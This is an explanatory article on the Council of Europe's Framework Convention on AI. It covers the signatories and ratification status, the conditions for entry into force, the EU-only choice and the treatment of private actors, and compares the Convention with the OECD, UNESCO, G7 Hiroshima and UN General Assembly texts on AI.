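# The Council of Europe AI Convention and the OECD, UNESCO, G7 and UN initiatives on AI

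## The Convention and the non-binding texts around it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"), whose full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is an international treaty on the risks that AI systems pose to people's rights and to democratic institutions. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By then governments had agreed on several other texts about AI through the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the UN General Assembly, but none of those is legally binding. The Convention will bind those who ratify it, once enough signatories have done so. By late October 2026, only the European Union had ratified it.

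The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It works mainly on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the European Court of Human Rights is part of it. Its members include all 27 EU countries, as well as non-EU states such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and Switzerland. It is not an EU body, but people often confuse it with two EU institutions, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. Much of its work is drafting treaties, which its members are free to join or not. States from other continents can join many of these treaties too. This allows a regional organisation to develop legal standards with global reach, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from a Berlin policy institute.

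### Signature, ratification and soft law

A state normally joins a treaty in two steps. By signing, it endorses the text and shows that it intends to join. By ratifying, it gives its final consent, in most countries after parliament has approved the treaty and the government has checked that domestic law complies. It then deposits a formal document with the treaty's keeper, in this case the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, and becomes a Party. The treaty's main provisions do not bind even a Party until the treaty enters into force, which happens once it has the ratifications required by its text.

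Ratification can come long after signature. The EU signed the Convention on the first day but took twenty months to ratify it, although it already had a detailed AI law of its own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Parliament's public record of legislative files. The member governments approved ratification on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

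The non-binding texts, which lawyers call soft law, are recommendations, principles, codes of conduct and resolutions that governments adopt as commitments or guidance. They need no ratification, and any effect they have begins on the day of adoption. A government that ignores one breaks a political promise and may have to explain itself to its peers, but it does not break international law.

### Who adopted what

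The table sets the Convention beside the five main non-binding texts.

| Text | Who adopted it, and when | Legal form | Whom it addresses | States behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention | Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, 17 May 2024 | Treaty, not yet in force | States and the EU | 20 states and the EU as signatories; one ratification (the EU) |
| OECD AI Principles | OECD Council, May 2019; new definition of an AI system in November 2023, further revision in May 2024 | Recommendation | Governments, and organisations that build or operate AI | 42 at adoption: 36 members and six non-members; more since |
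| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO's General Conference, November 2021 | Recommendation | Member states | 193, the whole membership at the time |
| Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 leaders, 30 October 2023 | Voluntary principles and code | Organisations developing advanced AI | Seven, and the EU |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly, 21 March 2024 | Resolution, without a vote | Member states, with appeals to companies and others | 193, the UN's whole membership |
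| General Assembly resolution 78/311 | UN General Assembly, 1 July 2024 | Resolution, without a vote | Member states and UN bodies | 193, the UN's whole membership |

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, and its AI Principles are the oldest text in the table. Non-members may adhere to them, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania did so at the start. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD, which is one reason the non-members are easy to miscount. The Convention takes its definition of an AI system from the Principles.

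UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Far more states support its Recommendation than the OECD's, although the United States was not a member of UNESCO when the General Conference adopted it. The G7, an informal group of seven large advanced economies, wrote the Hiroshima texts for companies and laboratories. Its governments back the code, which describes how developers, rather than states, should act.

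The two General Assembly resolutions came within four months of each other. The United States led the first, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Assembly has since created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI.

The figures in the last column measure different levels of commitment. A resolution that passes without a vote has the whole membership behind it in the sense that nobody objected strongly enough to ask for one. Adhering to the OECD text or signing a treaty takes a decision by each government, and ratifying a treaty usually also requires parliament's approval. The numbers drop as the demands rise, from 193 to a few dozen, then to 21, and finally to one. Governments have to do much more to join the Convention's list than UNESCO's, so the shorter list doesn't show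 that they like the Convention's content less.

### From the 2019 committee to the 2024 treaty

The Convention took almost five years to prepare. In 2019 the Council of Europe set up the ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether such a convention was feasible. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) replaced it in early 2022 and drafted the text. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of all 46 members, adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the treaty opened for signature that September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius.

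The 46 members did not draft alone. The EU took part, as did 11 non-member states, which the Council of Europe named on adoption: seven from the Americas (Argentina, Canada, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay) and four from elsewhere (Australia, the Holy See, Israel and Japan). A further 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also contributed, by the Council of Europe's count. China, India and Russia had no part in it. (Russia had been a member of the organisation until its expulsion in March 2022, a few weeks before the first drafting session.)

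After the Convention was adopted, the CAI turned to HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The CAI's mandate ended in 2025, and a Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies replaced it.

Participation in the drafting still matters because it decides who may sign. Article 30 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) opens signature to the organisation's members, the EU and the non-members that helped to write it. Article 31 allows the Committee of Ministers to invite other states to accede (join in a single step, without a prior signature), but only after the treaty has entered into force and only if all existing Parties agree. Brazil, India and Kenya therefore cannot join at present. Mario Hernández Ramos, who chaired the CAI, has described the treaty as open for signature by non-members whether or not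 they took part, but the articles do not support that reading.

### The signatories

On 23 October 2026, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories. Ten signed on the opening day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. Montenegro signed in November 2024. Canada and Japan (on the same day in February), Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, and Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in 2025. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) noted at the time that Albania's signature on 15 June brought the total to 21.

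Fifteen of the 21 signatories are members of the Council of Europe. Of its 46 members, the 19 outside the EU are the ones that could be expected to sign, and all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have done so. Of the 11 non-members that helped draft the Convention, only five have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not.

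All G7 members are covered, if one counts the EU's signature for France, Germany and Italy. No African state has signed, and Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America. The aim stated in the preamble is "a globally applicable legal framework", but the signatories are still mainly European, with a few influential states from elsewhere.

### What is missing for entry into force

Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify the treaty, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe, before it can enter into force. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month period that begins when this requirement is met.

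So far, only the EU's ratification counts towards the required five. It doesn't count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not itself a member, although all its member states are. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Norway, Iceland, the United Kingdom and Japan would be enough, but Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States would not, because none of them is a member.

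If the last ratification needed arrives on 15 January 2027, the three months end on 15 April and the Convention enters into force on 1 May. Because it takes effect on the first of a month, the wait is always more than three months but never much more than four. The same waiting period applies to anyone who ratifies after the threshold has passed, counted from their own ratification.

Several web pages wrongly describe the treaty as already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the auditing company BABL AI, states that the treaty had passed the ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among those that had ratified. None of this is correct. France has not signed the treaty, and the United Kingdom and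 Norway have signed but had not ratified it by October 2026. The first ratification came six months after the supposed date of entry into force. The Council of Europe's own overview can also mislead, though less seriously, because it lists the EU under "Parties" without adding that the treaty does not yet bind the EU or anyone else.

Because of the delay, the Conference of the Parties, the body of Party governments that will follow up the treaty, does not exist yet. No one has to report on implementation yet, because the first report is due within two years of becoming a Party. The Committee of Ministers also cannot yet invite further countries to accede.

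Some of the missing ratifications will not come soon. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but it wants to change Swiss law first, with new rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The public consultation on the draft law is planned for spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. Parliament would then have to consider the bill, so Switzerland is unlikely to be among the first five to ratify unless the others are slow too.

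### Why no EU country appears on the list

France, Germany, Poland and the other 24 EU members are absent because the EU joins in their place. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Union alone may conclude an international agreement if that agreement could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The Commission applied this test in June 2025 in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), which EU Monitor reproduces. It found that the Convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Both cover public bodies and private companies but leave out national security, military matters and much of research. The Commission therefore concluded that the Convention should be an "EU only" agreement rather than a "mixed" one, which the Union and its members would each have joined.

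The member governments accepted the argument in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The treaty still binds their countries, because EU law makes agreements the Union concludes binding on its member states.

However, the choice of an EU-only agreement makes the ratification threshold harder to meet. Of the Council of Europe's 46 members, the 27 in the EU, including most of the large ones, can't count towards the three member ratifications required, which must now come from the other 19. Had the agreement been mixed, any three EU countries could have met that condition.

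The governments did leave themselves a way to join the Convention later. The EU will ask for 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. The Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single other Party could block the request. If the EU fails to get the votes, the Commission should propose that the member states accede alongside the Union. But the Conference will settle its rules only after the Convention has entered into force, so these accessions would come too late to help bring it into force.

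## What the Convention shares with the other texts and what it leaves out

### A definition from the OECD

The Convention borrows most clearly from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), whose definition of an AI system, as revised in November 2023, it repeats almost word for word. Article 2 describes a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. Where the OECD's definition says that these outputs "can influence" physical or virtual environments, the Convention has "may influence". The drafters gave no reason for the change, and it is hard to think of a system that would meet only one of the two definitions.

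The 2023 revision added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). The Convention therefore covers chatbots and image generators without a separate rule for them.

The Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, explains the drafters' choice. It helps to interpret the articles but is not authoritative. The drafters praised the quality of the OECD's work, and they also wanted the terms to match so that governments could apply several AI texts domestically in a more coherent way. For details, they took note of the OECD's separate memorandum on the revised definition. They excluded from the definition simple software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as a program that flags every benefit claim above a fixed sum.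 Parties may make the definition more precise in their own law, but they may not narrow it.

The Convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, a phrase that the articles leave undefined. The Explanatory Report gives eight examples, which the drafters based on OECD work:

1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. development, including fine-tuning an existing model
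4. testing, verification and validation
5. supply
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

The drafters left the list of stages open because the stages differ between technologies and will change. The OECD was revising its own list at about the same time. Its report to its governing Council (OECD, 2024) proposed replacing a two-level scheme with a single level.

According to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of AI and its AI lifecycle. This is accurate for the Council of Europe but overstated for the UN. General Assembly Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), does not define AI, and its own list of eleven lifecycle stages includes sale and procurement. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022)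 deliberately avoids a single definition, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology. The G7's code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process covers only "the most advanced AI systems" and sets no threshold for what counts as advanced.

### The sources the drafters listed

The Explanatory Report lists the texts on AI that the drafters took into account. The OECD AI Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, the two Hiroshima texts and the EU's AI Act come from outside the Council of Europe. The rest are the Council of Europe's own, including a 2020 recommendation on algorithms and human rights. The report also gives a shorter list of political declarations that inspired the negotiations, including the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. The treaty itself names none of these texts, and its preamble only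 notes "relevant efforts" by other organisations.

Neither list includes a General Assembly resolution on AI, largely because of the dates. The drafting committee held its last session from 11 to 14 March 2024, and its chair called the text almost finalised at the opening, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024). The committee finished on 14 March, as the Secretary General announced the next day in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* (2024). The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 a week later, on 21 March. UN News (2024) described it as the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, so the committee had no earlier one to draw on. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 in July, after the Convention's adoption.

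The drafters had little time to add resolution 78/265, though. Its draft is dated 11 March, the day the committee's last session opened. The list does include the AI Act, which the Explanatory Report dates to 13 March, when the European Parliament approved it, a day before the session ended. The drafters could also have added the resolution before the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in May, but by then the negotiations were over.

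The Convention is linked to the UN mainly through human rights treaties. Its preamble names the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two UN covenants of 1966 (on civil and political rights, and on economic, social and cultural rights) and the conventions on the rights of children and of people with disabilities. The Explanatory Report lists eight UN treaties. These treaties matter because Article 4 requires each Party to keep AI activities consistent with its existing human rights obligations. The drafters stressed that they did not intend to create new rights. Canada, Israel and Japan are outside the European Convention on Human Rights, so much of the human rights law they share with the European signatories comes from the UN treaties.

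### How the principles compare

Articles 7 to 13 of the Convention set out seven principles. The table shows the nearest equivalent to each in the other texts.

| The Convention | OECD | UNESCO | Hiroshima Process code | Resolution 78/265 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7) | Dignity and autonomy, in a list of values | Dignity as the foundation of human rights | "Human-centricity"; no mention of dignity | "Human-centric" systems; no mention of dignity |
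| Transparency and oversight, including identification of AI-generated content (Article 8) | Plain information on the factors behind an output; human oversight | Explanations and reasons for decisions; human oversight | Public reports on significant releases; watermarks | Notice, explanation and human oversight; watermarks or labels |
| Accountability and responsibility (Article 9) | Traceable data and decisions; risk management | Responsibility always with people or legal entities, never with the AI | Published policies on governance and risk | Redress and accountability for people whom automated decisions harm |
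| Equality and non-discrimination (Article 10) | Fairness and lower inequality | Non-discrimination; a separate policy area on gender | Attention to bias in tests and training data | Action against bias in data; a smaller gender gap in digital access |
| Privacy and personal data (Article 11) | Privacy and data protection, in a list of values | Data protection laws, informed consent, access to and erasure of data | Safeguards for personal data | Safeguards for personal data throughout the life cycle |
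| Reliability (Article 12) | Robust, secure and safe systems that people can override | Prevention of safety and security risks | Tests, monitoring after release, security controls | Tests before deployment; security safeguards |
| Safe innovation in supervised test environments (Article 13) | Controlled environments for tests | Regulatory sandboxes, to try out rules before adoption | Secure test environments, without a regulator's supervision | Support for innovation; no test environments |

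Transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability appear in all five texts. This doesn't prove that the Convention's drafters copied these principles from the other four. They credit the OECD with the definition of an AI system and the lifecycle, but they trace privacy, for instance, to older human rights treaties. The reference to AI-generated content in Article 8 reflects the Convention's date. The Hiroshima code and resolution 78/265, from the same few months, have similar provisions. The UNESCO Recommendation, from 2021, asks governments to make sure that people can tell an AI system from a living being, but it has no provision on marking content.

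The texts differ more in whom they address. The Convention's principles are for governments. Articles 7 to 11 require governments to "adopt or maintain measures", Article 12 requires measures on reliability only "as appropriate", and Article 13 merely calls on governments to enable test environments. The G7's code is for developers, who need to know what to test for. Governments can settle such details in their own law, which partly explains why Article 12 deals with reliability in a single sentence while the code has pages on testing and security.

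### Remedies, bans and the wider agenda

The Convention is most specific about what happens after an AI system has harmed someone's rights. Article 14 requires each Party to ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and requires Parties to seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, where the context calls for it.

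These duties have limits. A Party must provide remedies only to the extent that its existing international obligations require them. Each Party also decides which effects on human rights are significant and when a system has substantially informed a decision.

Most of the other texts also address how people can challenge decisions made with AI. The OECD wants people to be able to challenge an output that harms them, and the General Assembly encourages review of automated decisions. UNESCO is more concrete than the Convention in one respect, since it recommends that people be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The Convention's Explanatory Report mentions human review as an example of a safeguard, but the articles do not require it. Unlike the other texts, the Convention connects the steps from the records to the complaint. Only the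 Hiroshima code has nothing comparable. It encourages developers to let outsiders report faults in a system, but gives someone who has lost a job or a benefit no way to challenge the decision.

UNESCO goes further than the Convention on prohibited uses. Its Recommendation states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that as a rule people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The UN General Assembly calls on states to refrain from or cease using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, but it names no particular uses. The Convention contains no ban. Its preamble opposes using AI for repressive purposes, including unlawful surveillance, but Article 16 only obliges each Party to assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two Parties could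 therefore comply with Article 16 while reaching opposite conclusions about the same technology.

UNESCO also covers several subjects that the Convention barely mentions. It asks member states to assess the carbon footprint and energy consumption of AI, protect endangered languages, teach AI ethics at all levels of education and support workers whose jobs are at risk. The Convention's preamble lists the environment and employment as wider matters for consideration, and its coverage of education is limited to an article on digital literacy. Development aid is the main subject of resolution 78/265, which calls for funding, training and technology transfer for poorer countries. The Convention's closest provision encourages parties to help other states act consistently with the treaty and join it, which is legal help rather than help with building AI.

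Most of these gaps follow from the organisations' mandates. The drafters confined the Convention to the Council of Europe's field, which is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They chose not to expressly regulate the economic side of AI. UNESCO likewise concentrated on education, science, culture and communication.

The Hiroshima code addresses another gap in the Convention, the dangers of the most capable models. It asks developers to test, with outside help, whether a model could make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or could copy itself or train other models. It also asks them to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that would let a thief run the model. The Convention mentions none of these dangers by name. Article 16 requires tests "where appropriate" before first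 use and after significant changes, but it directs them at risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government could treat a weapons risk as a threat to the right to life, but the Convention does not make that connection.

### National security, defence and research

Article 3 exempts three areas from the Convention, each in a different way. A Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out, but it may choose to. Such activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The Convention still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when their purpose is civilian.

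The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from the organisation's work, so the drafters had little choice, and they used the statute's wording.

The Convention exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once the developer releases a system, it should in principle comply with the Convention, including in how the developer designed and built it.

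The non-binding texts mostly have a wider scope. The OECD's Recommendation has no exception for defence, national security or research, and it covers the AI lifecycle from planning onwards. UNESCO's Recommendation starts earlier, with research, and includes security, policing and dual use among its ethical concerns. The Hiroshima code applies throughout development and is stricter before release than after it. Only resolution 78/265 has a comparable exclusion, as it is limited to "the non-military domain", but it doesn't exempt national security as such, and it covers design and development. Governments probably find a broad scope easier to accept in a text that isn't legally binding, although the Council of Europe's statute is enough to explain the Convention's defence exclusion.

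### An example: a welfare fraud system and an unreleased model

Suppose the Convention is in force, and a city in a country that is a Party buys a system from a private developer to flag welfare claims for possible fraud. The system has learned from past cases which claims look suspicious, so it counts as AI under the Convention. The developer is also training a far more advanced model that it has not released.

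Under the Convention, the national government has to answer for the city, because the Explanatory Report counts municipal bodies as public authorities. The Convention also covers the developer's work if it runs the system for the city under contract. The government must have measures for assessing the risks, testing the system before first use where appropriate, and dealing with discrimination. If an official stops someone's payments largely because of a flag, the claimant should get enough information to contest the decision and should be able to complain to an authority. If the flag was only a minor factor, the government may conclude that it did not substantially inform the decision, and the claimant would then lose the right to that information.

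UNESCO's text covers the purchase itself in the most detail. It lists welfare among the sensitive uses of AI that oversight bodies, such as data protection authorities, should monitor, and it asks member states to arrange this. It also asks public authorities, including the city, to consider first whether AI is appropriate for the task. The claimant should learn that an algorithm was involved, get the reasons for the decision and be able to reach someone who can correct it.

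The OECD treats both the city and the developer as "AI actors", each responsible according to its role. They should keep data and decisions traceable, manage the risks and, where feasible, explain in plain terms why the system flagged a claim. The General Assembly encourages governments to promote notice, explanation and human oversight, and calls on them to stop using the system if it cannot operate in line with human rights law. It extends that call "where applicable" to other users, who could include the city.

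The Hiroshima code probably does not apply to the fraud system, because a tool for sorting claims is unlikely to be among the most advanced AI systems. If the system ran on one of the most advanced models, the code would apply to the model's developer. The accompanying guiding principles could then also apply to the city, because they refer to organisations "developing and using" advanced AI.

Of these texts, the code is the most demanding about the unreleased model. Under the code, the developer should test the model at several points before release, including for weapons and hacking risks, restrict access to the weights, and guard against theft by insiders. On release, the developer should publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and test results.

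The OECD asks developers to manage risks at every phase of an AI system's life cycle, but does not list the dangers. UNESCO wants developers to run broad tests on any system that may threaten human rights before they put it on the market. The UN General Assembly encourages governments to promote testing and risk reduction during design and development.

The Convention, by contrast, does not yet apply to the model. It would apply before release if the developer tested the model on the city's live claims, since a wrong result could then cause a real person to lose their benefits. Even while the exemption lasts, governments that are Parties must, as appropriate, share information about significant risks found in research. If the developer were building the model for the army, neither the Convention nor resolution 78/265 would apply, but the other three texts still would.

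## Whether it is the first binding treaty on AI, and what binding adds

When the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in May 2024, the Council of Europe called it the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" meant to keep the use of AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Later versions of the claim are broader. The Council of Europe's page on the Convention calls it the first such treaty "in this field". In October 2026, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the Council of Europe's main website, described the Convention as the "world's first internationally binding legal text on the issue".

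All three versions describe the Convention as international law, as binding and as the first of its kind. It is certainly a treaty, but it does not bind anyone yet, and whether it came first depends on how the claim is worded.

### Binding in form, but not yet in force

The Convention is a binding treaty because it creates legal duties for those who ratify it, but those duties do not apply until it enters into force. For now, the general law of treaties requires signatories only not to defeat the Convention's purpose, which is a much weaker duty than carrying it out.

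The EU's AI Act was in force before the Convention opened for signature, but it is not a treaty. The EU's own institutions adopted it as a regulation, and it applies directly to companies and public bodies within the EU's legal system. It therefore does not contradict the claim that the Convention is the first treaty on AI. However, it weakens the October 2026 wording, because a law that applies in 27 countries is arguably also an "internationally binding legal text".

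The Law Society of Ireland's *First binding international treaty on use of AI* describes the Convention as the legal umbrella under which the AI Act sits. The description is fair in that the Convention is more general than the AI Act, but the AI Act would still apply if the Convention never entered into force.

### Earlier treaties that cover AI

The oldest other candidate for the first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's own Convention 108, which dates from 1981 and has been in force since 1985. It protects people when their personal data is processed automatically. It does not mention AI, but it applies to any AI system that processes personal data, such as one that scores loan applicants. A 2018 protocol sets out a modernised version, Convention 108+. Article 9 of that version gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing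 unless someone takes their views into account. The AI Convention has no similar provision, as Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Trade agreements have a stronger claim to be first, because some of them mention AI. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) on 12 June 2020, more than four years before the Convention opened for signature. The three countries commit to adopting ethical governance frameworks for AI, based on principles including explainability, transparency and fairness, according to *Signed New Zealand, Chile and Singapore Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. South Korea joined in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026, and eight more economies, including China and Canada, have applied, according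 to the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*.

How much a clause of this kind requires depends on its verbs. In the UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement Chapter 20 Innovation*, the two countries "shall endeavour to" collaborate on governance frameworks for emerging technologies and promote their adoption. They shall also endeavour to "take into consideration" international principles, in particular the OECD's, when they develop those frameworks. The agreement as a whole is binding, but this clause obliges the two governments only to try, so a government that considered the OECD AI Principles and then decided against them would still have complied.

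Other agreements are similar. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) surveyed nine trade agreements with dedicated AI provisions and found three common features. The parties recognise the technology's importance, promote governance frameworks in line with international ones, and cooperate, for example by sharing research. Six of the nine do not specify which international frameworks. The other three, which all include the United Kingdom, refer to the OECD AI Principles or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative from 2020. Australia and Singapore, whose digital agreement has been in force since December 2020, cover AI cooperation in a separate memorandum of understanding, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia and Singapore Digital Economy Agreement*.

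| Text | A treaty? | In force? | Is AI its main subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 (1981) | Yes | Yes | No; it covers automatic processing of personal data |
| DEPA (2020) | Yes | Yes | No; AI is one topic in a digital trade agreement |
| UK-Australia trade agreement | Yes | Yes | No; one clause covers AI among other technologies |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No; EU regulation | Yes | Yes |
| The Convention (2024) | Yes | No | Yes |

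The drafters knew about the trade agreements. Article 27 lets Parties go on applying earlier agreements on matters the Convention covers, as long as they respect its object and purpose. According to paragraph 146 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, these include trade agreements that regulate activities within the AI lifecycle. This implies that binding agreements on AI could already exist, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Convention is the first binding text on the issue.

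The Convention can more accurately be called the only treaty among these texts with AI as its main subject, and the first to set out general legal duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the risks of AI. The May 2024 announcement came close to this description, but later versions dropped the qualification that made it accurate.

### What the duties require

Most of the central duties in the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) oblige each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures, and "maintain" allows a Party to rely on law it already has. According to paragraphs 17 to 20 of the Explanatory Report, the measures can be new or existing, and can include legislation, court rulings, administrative guidance or even measures that are not legally binding. For example, if a country's equality law already covers employers who select staff by algorithm, the government may need no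 new statute for that part of the article on non-discrimination.

The Convention creates no new human rights, as paragraph 13 of the report confirms, but it adds a duty to make existing ones work when AI is involved. Under the commentary on Article 4, a Party has to review its human rights law and institutions and ensure that they are sufficient and effective as AI develops. For example, a government would have to check, if it has not already done so, whether its courts and equality body can handle a complaint about an algorithm.

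The strength of the duties varies from article to article. Article 9 requires measures "to ensure" accountability and responsibility for harm, while Article 5 requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. Article 20 only requires governments to "encourage and promote" digital skills. A Party with no measures on accountability would clearly breach Article 9, whereas a breach would be less clear if the article only required governments to endeavour. It would be much harder to show that a Party with weak measures was in breach, because Article 1 lets each Party adapt its measures to how severe and how likely the harm is.

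The Council of Europe chose a framework convention early on. Its feasibility study of December 2020 compared an ordinary convention, with more concrete obligations and rights for individuals, with a framework convention, which would set broad principles and leave states more discretion. Few of the organisation's treaties are framework conventions. Stoyanova lists the study's three arguments for using one: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to be bound, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

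Stoyanova argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker, because courts can draw on the AI Convention's principles as they develop human rights standards for AI. The European Court of Human Rights already uses other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone who complains to that court about a decision made with AI would still have to rely on an existing right, such as the right to privacy, but the judges could read that right in light of the AI Convention. One of the AI Convention's negotiators told GPPi that national judges could do the same. This influence on judges is probably the most important thing a treaty adds for an individual, at least in Europe. In Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, which are outside the European Court's jurisdiction, the effect would depend on domestic judges.

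Unlike support for a recommendation, ratification also requires a government to compare its law with the treaty and, as in Switzerland's case, perhaps to change that law first.

### The choice over private companies

The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's object and purpose. A Party can do this by applying the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

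Whether the treaty should cover private companies by default was one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations, according to Wade Hoxtell's study for GPPi. The negotiators considered two models. Under the opt-out model, the treaty would have covered companies unless a Party exempted itself. Under the opt-in model, it would have covered them only if a Party chose to include them. The European Commission wanted the opt-out model, which was closer to the AI Act. The United States insisted on opt-in, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

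Hoxtell attributes the American position to domestic law. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing statutes. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators could therefore accept duties for government use of AI and for government contractors, but not for the private sector as a whole. They said the United States could sign only on those terms.

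Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, also thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They could take this position because the AI Act would cover companies in their countries whatever the Convention required. The opt-in approach prevailed, but the Commission won the requirement that each Party declare how it will deal with private companies. This compromise let the United States sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

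Companies had little reason to contest the text, because those in the United States expected no new rules from it and those in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Firms such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but private-sector attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023.

The evidence for this account is good but limited. The drafting group met confidentially, and Stoyanova found nothing in the public records of the plenary meetings about the positions of individual states. Hoxtell relied on press reports and seven interviews from July and August 2025, with interviewees including a government participant, a Commission representative and members of the committee's bureau. Stoyanova's comparison of the published drafts also supports the account. She concludes that the drafters lowered the level of protection,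 notably by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly.

Hoxtell goes too far, however, when he writes that the treaty excludes private-sector applications. A Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" avoids the list of specific obligations, but it must still address the risks from private companies and would break the treaty if it did nothing. The Explanatory Report accepts administrative and even voluntary measures, so a government could try to comply with the binding treaty through soft law, such as an industry code of conduct.

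By 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database recorded declarations on this point from only three of the 21 signatories, and they differ sharply:

- **Norway** declared in September 2024 that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification.
- **Ukraine** declared in May 2025 that it will take other appropriate measures, but did not say which.
- **The EU** declared in May 2026 that it will apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It added that other EU laws may also contribute.

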